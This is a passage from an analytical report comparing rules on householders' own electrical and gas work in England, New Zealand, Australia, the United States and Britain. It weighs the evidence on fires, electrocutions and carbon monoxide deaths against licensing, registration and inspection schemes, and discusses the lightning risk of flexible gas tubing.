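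The data can't support MAPJ1's conclusion that fires had become more common than they would have been without Part P. The second line includes all the years before the rule, which blurs the comparison, and the figures include Scotland, where Part P did not apply. Officials also changed how they recorded fires after 2007. Recorded fires from wiring, plugs and extension leads rose from 2,900 in 2007/08 to 4,000 in 2010/11, and the new recording method may account for some of that increase.

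The analysis is stronger evidence against the original forecast. Officials had expected 441 fewer fires a year from fixed wiring alone, but the number of recorded wiring fires was slightly higher in 2007/08 than in 2004/05, before the records changed. The department's count for England also showed wiring fires rising. Its 2012 assessment lowered the predicted reduction to 1,159 fires a year in England, because fewer fires could be attributed to bad electrical work than it had thought. The department had no new evidence that Part P prevented such fires.

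### The 2013 reform

In December 2012 the government announced that it would make fewer jobs notifiable. Foster's statement to Parliament as the responsible minister, *Changes to the building regulations*, gave the example of a householder facing a charge of more than £240 for one extra socket in a kitchen. From 6 April 2013 that job was no longer notifiable, and neither were other alterations to existing circuits in kitchens, gardens and the parts of a bathroom away from the bath and shower. New circuits and replacement fuse boxes remained notifiable.

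The department expected the number of notifiable amateur jobs to fall by 45%, from 47,500 to about 26,400 a year, and householders to save £5.3 million. It valued the loss of safety at only £0.5 million a year. People were least likely to report small alterations, and inspectors were least likely to discover them, so the duty to report them achieved little. The department also believed that most of Part P's benefit came from the good work of registered installers, who did more than 90% of notifiable jobs, rather than from checking amateurs.

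Tonge asked the Lords to express regret at the change. The wiring that killed her daughter was a plug and cable for a kitchen cooker hood, which she called "a very simple thing". Hanham replied that the job might have counted as more than minor because it probably involved the fuse box. Opponents also disputed how much support the reform had. The government reported that 65% of consultation respondents favoured making more work non-notifiable, but on kitchens specifically, 51% were in favour and 43% against.

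Hanham stressed that all work, notifiable or not, still had to be safe. Baroness Smith, a former minister for building regulations, asked, "How will we know?" The government's answer was to monitor shocks, fires, registrations, qualifications and sales of test equipment, none of which would show whether an amateur had wired a kitchen socket correctly. Tonge withdrew the motion, but a year later the Commons committee called the remaining duty "effectively a dead letter" because nobody was publicising or enforcing it.

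The committee was right about the duty, but the department had the better argument for the reform. A reporting rule that most people ignore offers little protection, and dropping the least risky jobs let inspectors concentrate on new circuits. But the reform gave amateurs little more reason to report this more dangerous work.

### Work that nobody reports

An online survey of 778 homeowners at the start of 2015 gives some idea of how many would. It was part of Lychgate's *Part P* (2015), which also used questionnaires and interviews with building control teams. The two bodies representing council and private building inspectors commissioned the research.

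Half of the homeowners would not attempt any of the electrical jobs on the list, but 12% felt able to extend a circuit and 5% to rewire a house. Of the 97 people who would extend a circuit, 62% would not have anyone check the work, which has often been legal since 2013. But rewiring a house is always notifiable, and 44% of the 41 people who would attempt it did not expect to get it checked. Half of those who would install an electric shower did not expect a check either. These groups are small and were describing what they might do, so the percentages are rough.

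Even so, they suggest that inspectors miss nearly all of this work. If half of the 26,400 notifiable amateur jobs each year went unreported, that would be around 13,000, or about 40 for each council. But 60% of council teams said they came across unreported electrical work, by amateurs or tradespeople, fewer than three times a year. Only about a fifth said they found it roughly ten times a year or more.

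Inspectors mostly found problems while visiting a building for another reason, such as an extension. A householder who only adds a shower circuit gives them no reason to visit. Shops sell the cable to anyone, so buying it doesn't alert the council either.

When inspectors did find doubtful work, they usually got it put right. They intervened about 12,100 times in the 2013/14 financial year, counting work by tradespeople as well as amateurs. Their first approach was enough in 89% of cases, and about one case in a thousand led to a prosecution. Of the building control staff interviewed, 72% said do-it-yourselfers were mainly responsible for work that broke the rules, while 12% named small contractors registered with a scheme. These opinions are based on the cases the staff happened to see, which seldom include registered firms' work. But they fit the incentives, since registered firms have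 a cheap way to comply and something to lose if they don't.

### The rule in 2026

The government had promised to review Part P in 2015. It planned to do the review itself, updating the 2012 analysis with newer accident and fire figures and adding the numbers of notified jobs and third-party certificates. This could not have fixed the main problem with the earlier estimate, which was that it had no way to separate the effects of Part P from those of other changes in housing. The Department for Communities and Local Government (2015) sent the Commons committee a memorandum on Part P dated 3 March 2015.

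Approved Document P, the official guidance on meeting the rule, has not changed since the reform. The government's page still offers the edition published in January 2013. The Building Safety Regulator has been required since April 2023 to keep building standards under review and advise ministers on updates. The regulator's *The Building Regulations etc. (Amendment) (England) Regulations 2026* (2026) announces new guidance on energy and ventilation. The technical standard has changed, and Electrical Safety First's *IET & BSI publish Amendment 4 (2026) to BS 7671:2018* (2026) describes a fourth amendment to the 2018 edition of BS 7671.

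A householder in England can add a socket to an existing kitchen circuit without telling anyone, as long as the work is safe. To run a new circuit for a cooker, the householder must notify building control or find a registered electrician willing to certify the work.

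## Householders' own wiring in New Zealand, Australia and the United States

New Zealand, like England, lets householders wire their own homes, but an inspector must test any new cabling and connect it to the supply. In much of Australia, nearly all of this work is illegal without a licence, although Australia and New Zealand share a wiring standard, AS/NZS 3000.

### New Zealand's exemption

Regulation 57 of the New Zealand Government's *Electricity (Safety) Regulations 2010* lists the work an owner may do, including replacing switches, sockets, light fittings, thermostats and fuse links, and connecting an appliance that is wired directly into the house. An owner may also move an existing socket if plastic-sheathed cable supplies it. The owner has to test this work, but nobody else has to check it.

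New cabling has stricter rules. An owner may install, extend or alter a circuit, but must not put a hand, or any material they are holding, inside an enclosure that is likely to contain live conductors. Before the circuit goes live, a person authorised to inspect mains work must test it and certify that it meets the wiring standard. According to WorkSafe, the national regulator, a licensed inspector then connects the circuit and issues a certificate of compliance.

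An amateur adding a kitchen socket in Auckland can therefore run the cable, fix the box and wire the socket, but must leave the final connection to the inspector. In England the same socket needs no outside check. The New Zealand rule uses connection to the supply as a control point, because the new socket is useless without it. But the barrier is only legal, since the switchboard is on the owner's property and the owner could make the connection with a screwdriver.

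The regulation requires the check before connection but doesn't require it before the owner closes the wall. WorkSafe advises owners to consult the inspector before starting work, which lets the inspector ask to see the cables while they are still exposed.

New Zealand's exemption covers only people who own the house, live in it and take no payment for the work, so landlords and tenants can't use it. It also excludes houses with unusually large supplies (more than 80 amperes on a single-phase connection). Owners must follow the Energy Safety Service's code of practice, *NZECP 51:2004 Homeowner/occupier's electrical wiring work in domestic installations*, which doesn't cover switchboards, swimming pools, saunas, fire alarms or wiring in conduit. An owner who later sells the house may still be liable for the workmanship, as the electricity network company Orion warns in *Home electrical safety*.

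### The Australian ban

In Western Australia, only a licensed electrician may work on a home's electrical installation, according to the *‘Don’t DIY’ electrical and gas safety campaign* run by the state's regulator, Building and Energy.

Breaking the licensing rules is an offence, and the state has applied them to more than house wiring. In 2020 a warehouse worker followed internet videos to turn microwave-oven parts into a high-voltage device for burning patterns into wood. Another man died while handling it. The worker pleaded guilty in December 2021 to breaching the electricity licensing regulations, according to ECD Online's *Electric shock death by DIY device* (2022).

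Other states take a similar position. The Queensland Government's *Don't do your own electrical work* warns against installing even a light switch. Victoria's regulator, Energy Safe Victoria, says doing one's own electrical work is illegal and has used the format of a YouTube tutorial to tell people to hire an electrician. Its research found that people are most tempted to do small jobs themselves, such as changing a socket or a light switch. New Zealand allows owners to do these jobs without an inspection.

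Australian amateurs still die doing electrical work. A resident of Tennant Creek, in the Northern Territory, died after repairing a live air-conditioning unit in a workshop with no safety switch (the Australian name for an RCD), according to NT WorkSafe's *Electrocution risk for home DIY repairs*. New Zealand lets owners repair their own appliances, but they are supposed to disconnect the power first, so following its rules would also have prevented this death.

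### Counting the deaths

Australia and New Zealand look like a natural experiment because they share a wiring standard but have opposite rules about householders doing their own wiring. Their regulators count electrical deaths together through the Electrical Regulatory Authorities Council (ERAC). ERAC's *Electrical Fatal Incident Data Australia & New Zealand 2022* records eight deaths in the year to June 2023, or 0.25 per million people. Seven were in Australia and one in New Zealand.

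Those numbers are equivalent to about 0.27 deaths per million people in Australia and 0.19 in New Zealand. But one more death in New Zealand would have doubled its rate and put it above Australia's, so the longer record is more useful. In the table below, the totals are sums of ERAC's yearly counts, and the whole-period rates use average populations of about 22.7 million for Australia and 4.5 million for New Zealand.

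| Electrical deaths | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Total, July 2000 to June 2023 | 366 | 73 |
| Deaths per million a year, whole period | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Three-year average rate, 2000–01 | 1.87 | 1.39 |
| Three-year average rate, 2022–23 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Change in the three-year average | −79% | −76% |

Over 23 years the two countries had almost the same death rate. Most of these deaths had nothing to do with householders' wiring, so the similar rates don't show that the ban makes no difference.

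Five of the eight people who died in 2022–23 were killed in incidents involving overhead power lines. One of the five was the New Zealander, who was at work but was not an electrical worker. The sixth person, an Australian electrical worker, died on a customer's installation. The other two were members of the public in Queensland, whose deaths ERAC attributes to misuse of or interference with equipment or wiring. That category could include a householder's own wiring, but it also covers other mishandling. So at most two of the eight died while wiring their own homes, which Queensland forbids.

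WorkSafe's *Electrical and gas accidents*, the New Zealand regulator's annual report for 2025, gives an upper limit on deaths from householders' own wiring in that country. Between 1993 and 2025, 53 members of the public died from electric shocks, 33 of them in a domestic setting. Those 33 deaths average one a year and include every cause, such as broken appliances and worn-out wiring, so the number caused by owners' own wiring must be lower, and probably much lower. One member of the public died from a shock in 2024 and none did in 2025, the first year in the series without a notifiable shock accident.

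If the exemption caused one extra death every three years in a country of 5.2 million people, it would add about 0.06 to the yearly death rate per million. The average rate across the two countries fell by that much every year for other reasons, so an effect of this size could not be detected in the totals.

Both sets of figures also leave out house fires that follow an electrical fault, although a fire from a loose joint is one of the most likely long-term results of bad amateur work. WorkSafe doesn't generally investigate electrical fires unless there is evidence that equipment failed, partly because many go unreported.

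Even the number of deaths differs between sources. ERAC's table shows 27 in Australia in the two years to June 2016. For the same period, *Electrical injuries, deaths and hospitalisations 2014–15 and 2015–16* (2018), from AIHW, the national health statistics agency, reports 55 deaths from electrocution or lightning. ERAC excludes suicides, crimes and natural disasters, which probably explains much of the gap.

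A fair test would compare deaths and fires per job between householders and electricians doing the same kind of work. Neither country records how many sockets its householders install. In Australia, a survey would probably undercount these jobs, because householders would have to admit to an offence.

### Did the exemption reduce deaths?

Some opponents of the Australian ban go further and argue that New Zealand's exemption saved lives. Nev, an Australian posting on an electricians' forum in 2008, described a long-running argument over the claim that electrical deaths had fallen since New Zealand let owners do limited work. The reasoning is that if the work is legal, people who would do it anyway can read official guidance and call an inspector without fear of prosecution. This is plausible and resembles Nesbitt's case against the vehicle-charger rule.

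The death figures don't support the claim. New Zealand's rate fell by about three-quarters after 2000, but Australia's fell slightly more under the ban. Electricity became safer in both countries for shared reasons, likely including RCDs and safer appliances.

There is also no good "before" period to compare with. The exemption is in a 1992 Act, and the Energy Safety Service issued the present code in 2004 to replace a 1993 code on wiring in domestic premises. ERAC's figures begin in 2000 and WorkSafe's in 1993, so both probably start after owners gained permission. WorkSafe finds no clear long-term trend in the yearly number of fatal and injury accidents, although the five-year average has fallen somewhat. Part of that fall may come from a 2015 law change that made an injury notifiable only if the victim was admitted to hospital. Before that, treatment by a health practitioner was enough.

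The reasoning also has a weakness, because legal permission leads to an inspection only when the law requires one. New Zealand doesn't require one for switches, sockets and light fittings. In *Installing your own light fittings*, WorkSafe describes a fatal accident after a homeowner wired some new light fittings incorrectly. An inspector might have found the mistake, but the owner didn't have to call one.

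### Deaths wrongly blamed on amateurs

Early reports of individual cases can be wrong about who did the work, so they are not necessarily a better guide than national totals. In 2010 Trent Page died in the crawlspace under his house in Auckland. The NZ Herald's *Home handyman killed in holiday accident* quoted a man who said Britain had banned people from doing their own electrical work, which was not true, at least in England.

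Page had gone under the house to look at a leak from the hot-water cylinder, not to do electrical work. A licensed electrician had earlier swapped two conductors while installing a new mains cable, which made the house's earthing system live. The electrician did none of the required tests, and the inspector who checked the job missed the fault. A disciplinary board fined them NZ$7,000 and NZ$6,000 and ordered each to pay NZ$10,000 in costs, according to Scoop's *Action Taken Against Workers After Fatal Electrocution* (2013).

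Carters' *Home detention for tradesman’s death* (2024) reports another fatal mistake by someone in the trade. In 2024 a court sentenced an electrical worker to eight months' home detention because he had failed to test work that led to a death. The two cases show that a licence and an inspection can both fail on the same job, but they can't show that electricians are as dangerous as amateurs, since electricians do far more wiring.

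Other deaths are hard to classify. Wogan (2017), in *EEA Health & Safety Workshop 2017*, described a homeowner who was killed in 2007 when he drove a staple through a live cable while installing foil insulation under his floor. This was do-it-yourself work, but a ban on amateur wiring would not have prevented the death. Public debate has sometimes used even broader figures. One NZ Herald article said that do-it-yourself accidents had killed almost 600 people in a year, including people who fell from ladders. Electric shocks have killed fewer than two members of the New Zealand public a year.

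### American permits, tests and an insurer's letter

American rules on householders' wiring vary by state and often by city. Most commonly, householders must get a permit and then have the work inspected, as in Washington State. Some local governments also require owners to pass a short test before getting the permit. Others, including New York City, reserve nearly all electrical work for licensed electricians.

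Testing owners and inspecting their work catch different problems. A test can stop someone who doesn't know what an earth wire is for, but a person who passes may still leave a screw loose. An inspector can catch the loose screw, but only by checking that connection.

Inspectors often can't look at all of them. In *House of Corrections* (2003), an article in the electrical trade magazine EC&M, Dick Owen, the senior electrical inspector in St. Paul, Minnesota, explained that inspectors had time only for spot checks. Spot checks work reasonably well for licensed electricians, whose hidden connections are probably like the visible ones. Owen did not think inspectors could assume the same of a homeowner. An amateur's work therefore needs a more thorough inspection than an electrician's, but a standard visit may not allow time for it.

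Many owners never apply for a permit. Owen guessed that 50% to 60% of residential work in St. Paul had one. Minnesota required a permit even for a ceiling fan, but Owen could hardly remember anyone applying for one. Nebraska had just begun to require inspections of changes to existing homes, but Brian Allison, a contractor there, expected do-it-yourselfers to ignore the rule. These are old impressions from people in the trade, but they agree with the English evidence that householders seldom report small jobs. They also weaken the argument that legalising amateur work brings it into the open, because much of it goes unreported even where it is legal.

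In Massachusetts, the Town of Carlisle combines its permit with the letter confirming the home insurer's cover. If the finished work doesn't meet the code, the owner has to hire a licensed electrician to correct it, rather than fixing it and asking for another inspection, as an owner in Portland can. The electrician takes out a second permit and pays another fee.

The letter gives a say to a company that would lose money in a fire. But unlike the Chicago insurers who employed Merrill, the home insurer doesn't have to inspect the wiring or find out whether the owner can make a sound joint. The letter mainly ensures that somebody can pay for the damage. The prospect of paying an electrician to redo the job probably gives the owner a better reason to take care, though it may also deter the owner from applying.

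### Does stricter licensing make the work safer?

Bans and licences are both based on the assumption that trained people do safer work. This is very likely true when they are compared with people who have no training, but it is less obvious that making a licence harder to get improves safety further.

Kleiner and Park (2010), in *Occupational Licensing and Injuries and Death in Construction*, tested this for American electricians and plumbers between 1992 and 2007. They scored each state's licensing law on five elements, including apprenticeship, written and practical examinations, and continuing education. They then compared the scores with confidential government records of injuries in 39 states and of deaths nationwide. Their model for injuries was, in words:

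Injury rate = constant + β × licensing rules + γ × workforce characteristics + state effect + year effect + error

The number of interest is β, which is negative if stricter rules go with fewer injuries. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as a more dangerous mix of construction work, and the year effect accounts for national trends. With both in the model, the estimate depends mainly on whether injuries in states that changed their rules then moved differently from injuries elsewhere.

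Stricter licensing had little effect on death rates in either trade. In the most demanding version of the model, it was associated with somewhat fewer injuries among electricians, but no licensing measure had a statistically significant effect on how often plumbers were injured. Injured electricians lost fewer working days in states that required continuing education. Injured plumbers lost more days in states that required an examination, which is hard to explain and may be due to chance.

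The Center for Construction Research and Training, which the building trades' unions set up, funded the research. Those unions would presumably have welcomed evidence that licensing protects their members, so bias probably does not explain the weak result.

Kleiner and Park's study doesn't settle the question for householders, though, because it measured harm to the workers themselves, not to the people who later lived with the wiring. The most common cause of injury among electricians was overexertion in lifting, followed by falls from ladders, and an examination on wiring rules would not prevent either. The study also left out self-employed workers and states where cities or counties issue the licences. Because it compared stricter licensing with looser licensing, its results don't show how licensed electricians compare with amateurs. Kleiner and Park call their results a first approximation.

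### Who gains from a licence

If stricter licensing does little for safety, electricians may still support it because it limits competition. Kleiner and Park describe how a trade association can raise money from its members, lobby the chairs of the relevant legislative committees and supply volunteers for election campaigns. Its members stand to gain a good deal from stricter licensing, while each customer loses only a little from higher prices and so has less reason to organise against it. States licensed fewer than 5% of American workers in the early 1950s and at least 20% by 2000.

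This objection also applies to safety. If licensing makes electricians scarce and expensive, more people will be tempted to do the work themselves or put up with bad wiring. Licensing could then make houses less safe on average, even if it improves the work electricians do.

The evidence that electricians profit from licensing is weaker than the theory suggests. Kleiner and Park found that the overall strictness of licensing had no significant effect on wages in either trade. Requirements for apprenticeships, examinations and continuing education were associated with 6% to 7% higher hourly earnings for electricians, but union membership was associated with a difference of 27% to 32%. American contractors also did not seem to be losing much business to amateurs. In an informal poll by EC&M, 30% of respondents had lost work to do-it-yourselfers and another 30% had gained work by repairing their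 mistakes. Allison's firm earned a quarter of its $1 million in yearly residential income from such repairs, and he said he would gladly give up that income.

Defenders of licensing can also point out that a rule may benefit electricians and still protect customers. Most customers can't judge the quality of wiring, even after it is finished. A licence assures them that the electrician has had some training, and the regulator can take it away. After Page's death, the New Zealand authorities suspended the electrician's licence until he had completed a training course, which they could not have done to an amateur.

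This is a good argument for licensing people who wire other people's homes, but a weaker one for stopping owners from working on their own, because an owner isn't relying on a stranger's competence and bears much of the risk. The owner's family, neighbours and later buyers bear some of it too, which is a reason to inspect new circuits. New Zealand's rule requires that inspection but still lets owners change a light switch legally. Unless better figures on fires show otherwise, it seems more proportionate than Australia's.

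## Gas: registered fitters in Britain and flexible pipe in the United States

New Zealand lets householders run a new electrical circuit if an inspector tests it before it goes live. Britain's gas safety regulations have no such arrangement. They forbid anyone who is not competent from working on a gas fitting, even in their own home, and every business that does gas work must be on a public register.

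### Why the rules for gas are stricter

A badly connected gas pipe can leak, but suppliers add a smell to the gas so that people notice. Carbon monoxide, which forms when gas burns without enough air, has no colour or smell. Mains gas itself is not poisonous, as a minister explained in Hansard (1994). The poisoning risk comes from combustion products that escape into a room instead of going outdoors through the flue. An amateur can therefore make a gas-tight joint and still poison someone by blocking a vent.

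Victims may not realise what is happening, because the early symptoms resemble a cold and many people are asleep when the gas builds up. The danger can also appear years after installation, even if nobody has touched the appliance. A chimney may become blocked, or a neighbour's new extension may interfere with the flue, a problem that the Health and Safety Executive's *Gas safety* discusses in its advice to home owners. The person at risk may be a tenant or a later buyer who does not know who fitted the boiler.

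Gas explosions can also harm people in other homes. In 1968 an explosion involving a gas cooker in an 18th-floor flat brought down one corner of Ronan Point, a new 22-storey tower in East London, and killed four people. Ewen's *Before Grenfell* treats the disaster as a forerunner of the Grenfell Tower fire.

The nearest equivalent to an RCD is a carbon monoxide alarm, but an alarm doesn't turn off the boiler, so someone has to hear it and act.

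### From a voluntary list to a compulsory one

The gas trade responded to Ronan Point by forming the Confederation for the Registration of Gas Installers (CORGI) in 1970. Hansard (1971) describes it as a voluntary association supported by the gas industry and trade unions, so fitters could work without joining. From 1984 the law required anyone working on piped gas to be competent, but businesses still did not have to register.

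In April 1988 compulsory registration was only one of several proposals, according to Hansard's *Gas appliance installers*. Amending regulations made in 1990 introduced the requirement, as a minister told Parliament in Hansard (1991). HVP Magazine's *Does our industry need any more policing* gives 1991 as the year it took effect. That fits the Health and Safety Executive's *Gas Safe Register*, which says the CORGI scheme had run for "more than 17 years" when it ended in 2009. The Department for Communities and Local Government's assessment of Part P, the English wiring rule, dates the scheme to 1989, which is too early.

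The best date for compulsory registration is 1991. Earl Ferrers, a government minister, gave another date in 1996, when he told the House of Lords that the legal requirement had existed since 1994. But the 1994 regulations mostly combined existing rules (Hansard, 1994) and, from April 1995, extended registration to gas from tanks and cylinders.

At first only businesses had to register. From 1998 each fitter also needed a certificate of competence. Part P has no such check on individuals. On 1 April 2009 the Gas Safe Register replaced CORGI. Capita, a private company, runs the new register under an agreement with the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator.

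### What an unpaid householder may do

The law on gas work in Britain is less simple than many popular accounts, which suggest that only a registered engineer may do gas work. Rhondda Cynon Taf Council in Wales, for example, tells residents that nobody else may legally install a boiler, hob, oven or gas fire.

Regulation 3 of *The Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998* (1998) bars anyone from working on a gas fitting "unless he is competent to do so". The duty to register applies only to employers whose staff do gas work and to self-employed people who do it themselves. An unpaid householder must therefore be competent but does not have to be registered. HSE tells home owners that anyone "employed" to work on gas appliances must be registered, which fits this reading.

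A minister has also confused the two duties. In Hansard (1996), Lord Monkswell asked whether the regulations applied to householders doing their own work, and Ferrers replied that they did not, which was correct only for registration. Two years later, in Hansard (1998), Angela Eagle rightly said the competence requirement applied equally to registered fitters and to people doing "so-called 'DIY' work".

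The 2013 edition of the Health and Safety Executive's official code of practice, *Safety in the installation and use of gas systems and appliances*, defines competence as a mixture of practical skill, training, knowledge and experience. The code covers do-it-yourselfers and people who do gas work as a favour for friends and relatives. They need only enough competence for the job in hand, so someone fitting a cooker doesn't have to know how to service a boiler.

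However, the same code restricts gas work to people who have passed an assessment after an industry-recognised training course, or who have proved their competence through a certification scheme. The code is not quite law, but a court may find someone at fault for departing from it unless they can show that they met the legal duty in another way, as Eagle explained of an earlier code. A retired gas fitter could probably show this, but even if the cooker worked, someone who had learned the job from a video would find it much harder.

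A few small jobs have looser rules. The regulations don't cover a householder replacing a thermostat or timer, provided the work doesn't open a part that carries gas. Replacing the hose on a portable heater requires competence but not registration. HSE's *Gas Safety (Installation and Use) Regulations 1998 (GSIUR) as amended* (2018) introduces a newer edition of the code, updated to reflect 2018 changes that did not relax the law.

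Read literally, the registration rule could apply to a self-employed accountant who fits a cooker at home, because it refers to any self-employed person who does gas work. HSE's guidance applies it to gas engineering businesses, which is surely what the rule is for.

In practice, householders judge for themselves whether they meet the competence rule, and the authorities may look into it only after something goes wrong. The gas regulations require no permit or inspection for amateur work, although a council building inspector may have to approve a new boiler under separate building rules.

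### What the register checks

People who do gas work for a living face much more thorough checks. Each engineer carries a card with a photograph, an expiry date and a list of the kinds of work they may do, so a customer can see whether an engineer qualified for cookers is also qualified for boilers. Customers can also check the licence number online or by text message. This helps with a problem Baroness Turner raised in 1996, when CORGI had no procedure for recalling documents from fitters it had removed from its list.

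New businesses with no record go through a probationary period and must report all their gas work so that an inspector can look at it. Those returning to the trade with a history of complaints or unsafe work must do the same. For everyone else, inspectors concentrate on the businesses and engineers who seem riskiest, because they can't look at everything. In 1996 CORGI had about 150 inspectors for some 150,000 fitters.

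Suspension is the register's main sanction. The *Cross Government Report on Gas Safety and Carbon Monoxide (CO) Awareness* lists about 1,740 suspensions of businesses in 2024–25 for not allowing an inspection, a category that includes people who were ill or withdrew voluntarily. It lists just under 130 for failing to show or apply competence. Most suspensions are therefore weak evidence of the quality of a fitter's work, but the threat of suspension gives businesses a strong reason to allow inspections.

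That threat cannot deter someone who never registered. In 1995 the courts convicted 82 people or firms of offences related to gas work, 39 of them for working without registration. In 2024–25 HSE's gas prosecutions included 11 charges, 10 of which led to convictions, and one defendant went to prison for 12 months. These penalties are heavier than anything a householder is likely to face for failing to report a new shower circuit, but they apply only if someone finds the illegal work.

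### Deaths from carbon monoxide

HSE counts carbon monoxide deaths connected with the supply and use of gas in Great Britain. The averages below come from its yearly figures in Hansard (2000), Straight Statistics' *Carbon Monoxide* and the cross-government report. In some periods, the figure for the last year is provisional.

| Period | Average deaths a year |
|---|---|
| 1981–82 to 1985–86 | 64.4 |
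| 1986–87 to 1990–91 | 37.6 |
| 1991–92 to 1995–96 | 32.4 |
| 1996–97 to 1999–2000 | 30.5 |
| 2005–06 to 2009–10 | 12.6 |
| 2020–21 to 2024–25 | 1.8 |

The biggest early drop in recorded deaths, from 65 to 35 in 1986–87, came before registration was compulsory. Deaths from gas explosions fell from 27 to 12 in the same year, according to Hansard (1989). Some of the overall drop may not be real, because a new law changed how gas suppliers reported accidents that year. Officials had previously reclassified an injury as fatal if the victim later died, but under the new system the supplier might never learn of the death.

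In 2012 the Department for Communities and Local Government cited gas registration to argue for giving Part P more time. It said a review five years after gas registration began would have found no clear evidence of success, but a review after ten years might have. It was right about the first five years, with 34 deaths in 1989–90, 41 in the year to March 1993 and 29 in 1993–94.

The ten-year claim seems overstated, because the large fall in deaths came after 2000. Counting from 1991, deaths in the late 1990s averaged only about seven a year fewer than in the five years before registration. Chance alone could produce a difference of that size, especially since one faulty appliance can kill a whole family.

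Registration could still have caused much of it. Boilers last for years, so bad installations from the 1980s would have kept killing people through the 1990s, and individual fitters did not need certificates until 1998. But appliances were also changing over the same period. An open-flued boiler takes its air from the room and relies on a clear chimney to remove fumes. A room-sealed boiler draws air from outside and sends its exhaust back out, so a fault is much less likely to poison anyone indoors.

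HVP Magazine's *Gas Safety Trust calls for new boiler scrappage scheme* reports that people with open-flued boilers had four times the risk of a reportable incident. The trust's figures, which cover only natural gas and piped liquefied gas in homes, show deaths falling from between 21 and 24 a year in 1996–2000 to two in the year to June 2013. Both deaths involved open-flued appliances, one with a blocked chimney and the other an old boiler that nobody had serviced for many years. From 2005, English building rules required most new gas boilers to be condensing models, which are generally room-sealed.

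Deaths from other fuels offer a rough comparison. In 1991–1995 carbon monoxide from fossil-fuel appliances killed about 53 people a year in the UK. Subtracting the gas deaths leaves roughly 20 from coal, oil and other fuels. In 2020–2024 accidental carbon monoxide poisoning from any source killed about 25 people a year in England and Wales, at most about two of them because of gas. The definitions and areas differ, but deaths from other sources don't seem to have fallen much, while gas deaths fell by more than 90%. The cause was probably specific to gas, which fits both registration and safer boilers. Alarms explain the difference less well, since they detect carbon monoxide from any fuel.

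Recorded injuries have not shown the same steep fall as deaths. Gas-related carbon monoxide poisoning injured 94 people in 1988–89, 170 in 1992–93 and 133 in 2024–25. Faults could still have become rarer, because doctors may now recognise more mild cases and the reporting rules have changed.

HSE, which oversees the register, credits the fall in deaths to the register and its inspections, to manufacturers and to the public's use of alarms and servicing, but doesn't estimate the share of each. None of the figures here separates deaths caused by amateur work from those caused by registered fitters' work or by neglect, and the totals are uncertain. For 2009–10, the Gas Safety Trust found seven carbon monoxide deaths from all fuels in press reports, while a small charity that checked with coroners found 25. Registration probably saved lives by improving installation and servicing, but the timing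 suggests that replacing old appliances saved at least as many.

### A pipe that needs fewer joints

In the United States, a new kind of pipe, corrugated stainless steel tubing (CSST), made gas work itself easier. A fitter using rigid steel pipe has to measure and cut each length, thread both ends and screw it into the next fitting with a sealing compound. Every corner needs a joint, which could leak. CSST comes in a coil with a plastic jacket, usually yellow. The installer can bend it around corners and run a single length from a central manifold to each appliance, with a fitting only at each end.

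American codes began to accept CSST in the late 1980s. It saved labour, and installers no longer needed to know how to thread pipe. Having fewer joints was also a safety benefit. The new skills were simpler but still mattered. An installer has to cut the tubing cleanly, assemble the tubing maker's fittings correctly, choose the right diameter and put steel plates where a nail might go through the wall.

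The manufacturers therefore limited installation to people who had passed their own training. Omega Flex's instructions for its TracPipe brand, for example, require the installer to have completed the company's course and to meet any state or local licensing rules. This resembles the restriction on the connector for aluminium wiring, but it is easier to evade because cutting the tubing and tightening a fitting take ordinary tools. Home-improvement stores now sell some brands, and the training for them is online.

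### Lightning

CSST is flexible because its wall is only about a hundredth of an inch thick, roughly a tenth as thick as the wall of ordinary steel gas pipe. When lightning strikes a house or the ground near it, the voltage on the tubing can rise far above the voltage on nearby metal, such as a duct or an electrical cable, and an arc can jump between them. The arc can melt a small hole in the tubing and ignite the escaping gas, which then burns as a jet of flame inside a wall or ceiling.

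This happened at the Pennsylvania home of Terence and Judith Tincher in June 2007, according to the state supreme court's 2014 opinion in *Tincher v. Omega Flex*. Nobody was hurt, but the fire badly damaged the house. A jury found the company not negligent but liable for a defective product, and awarded the couple nearly $1 million. Pennsylvania's appeal courts later ordered a new trial because the jury had applied a legal test that the supreme court overruled in the same case.

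By then four manufacturers, including Omega Flex and Titeflex, had settled a larger lawsuit. In *Lovelis v. Titeflex*, a class action in an Arkansas state court, homeowners argued that CSST was vulnerable to lightning. The manufacturers agreed in 2006 to give eligible owners vouchers towards protecting their houses, without admitting that the product was defective. To get a voucher, an owner had to know that the house had CSST, hear about the settlement and submit a claim.

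The main protection is bonding, which means connecting the gas pipe to the building's electrical grounding system with a thick wire. When lightning strikes, the voltages on the pipe and the other metal then rise more nearly together, which makes an arc less likely. The wire can't remove the difference completely, because it resists a sudden change in current. The voltage along it is approximately

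V = L × (change in current ÷ time taken)

where L is the wire's inductance, roughly one microhenry per metre for a straight wire. If the current rises by 1,000 amperes in a microsecond, a five-metre wire has about 5,000 volts between its ends, and a 23-metre wire has about 23,000. A bonding wire should therefore be short.

The NFPA's National Fuel Gas Code has required bonding for CSST since its 2009 edition, with copper wire of at least 6 gauge, about 4 millimetres across. In 2010 the association's Standards Council asked for independent evidence that this bonding worked, so the requirement came before much of the research. The 2015 edition limited the wire's length to 75 feet, or 23 metres.

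In August 2012 Brennen Teel died in a fire at a friend's house in Lubbock, Texas, after lightning punctured the flexible gas tubing. The city then banned the standard yellow tubing in new work and later allowed more arc-resistant versions. Omega Flex had been selling one, CounterStrike, since 2004. Its black jacket conducts electricity and spreads an arc's energy over a larger area, so the arc is less likely to burn through the steel. Since 2018 the national code has let tubing listed as arc-resistant rely on the electrical grounding of the appliances it serves instead of a separate bonding wire.

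### A public register and a maker's training card

British gas engineers are listed on a register that covers every brand of boiler and that customers can search. Inspectors revisit some of the engineers' work, and the body that runs the register can stop a business from trading legally. An American CSST installer carries a manufacturer's card showing that they have taken a course on that company's product. State or local officials may also license the installer and inspect the job, but the manufacturer usually has no routine way to find out how the tubing was installed. The manufacturer also has a commercial reason to keep the course short, because a longer one makes its pipe less attractive compared with a competitor's.

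The British system is better at finding careless installers, but it would not have found the lightning hazard either. The tubing was vulnerable because of the thin wall that made it easy to use, and in the 1990s neither the makers' instructions nor their training yet covered the danger. A conscientious American installer could follow the instructions, protect the tubing from nails and pass a pressure test, which shows only whether the pipe leaks that day, and a public examiner using the same instructions would have passed the work.

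After house fires and lawsuits revealed the problem, the makers could add bonding to their courses and instructions. This helped with new houses, but not with tubing already inside walls unless someone came back to inspect it. Britain's routine of annual servicing by registered engineers would have helped here, because it brings a trained person back to the house.

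## Plumbing: easy-fit pipe and who pays when it fails

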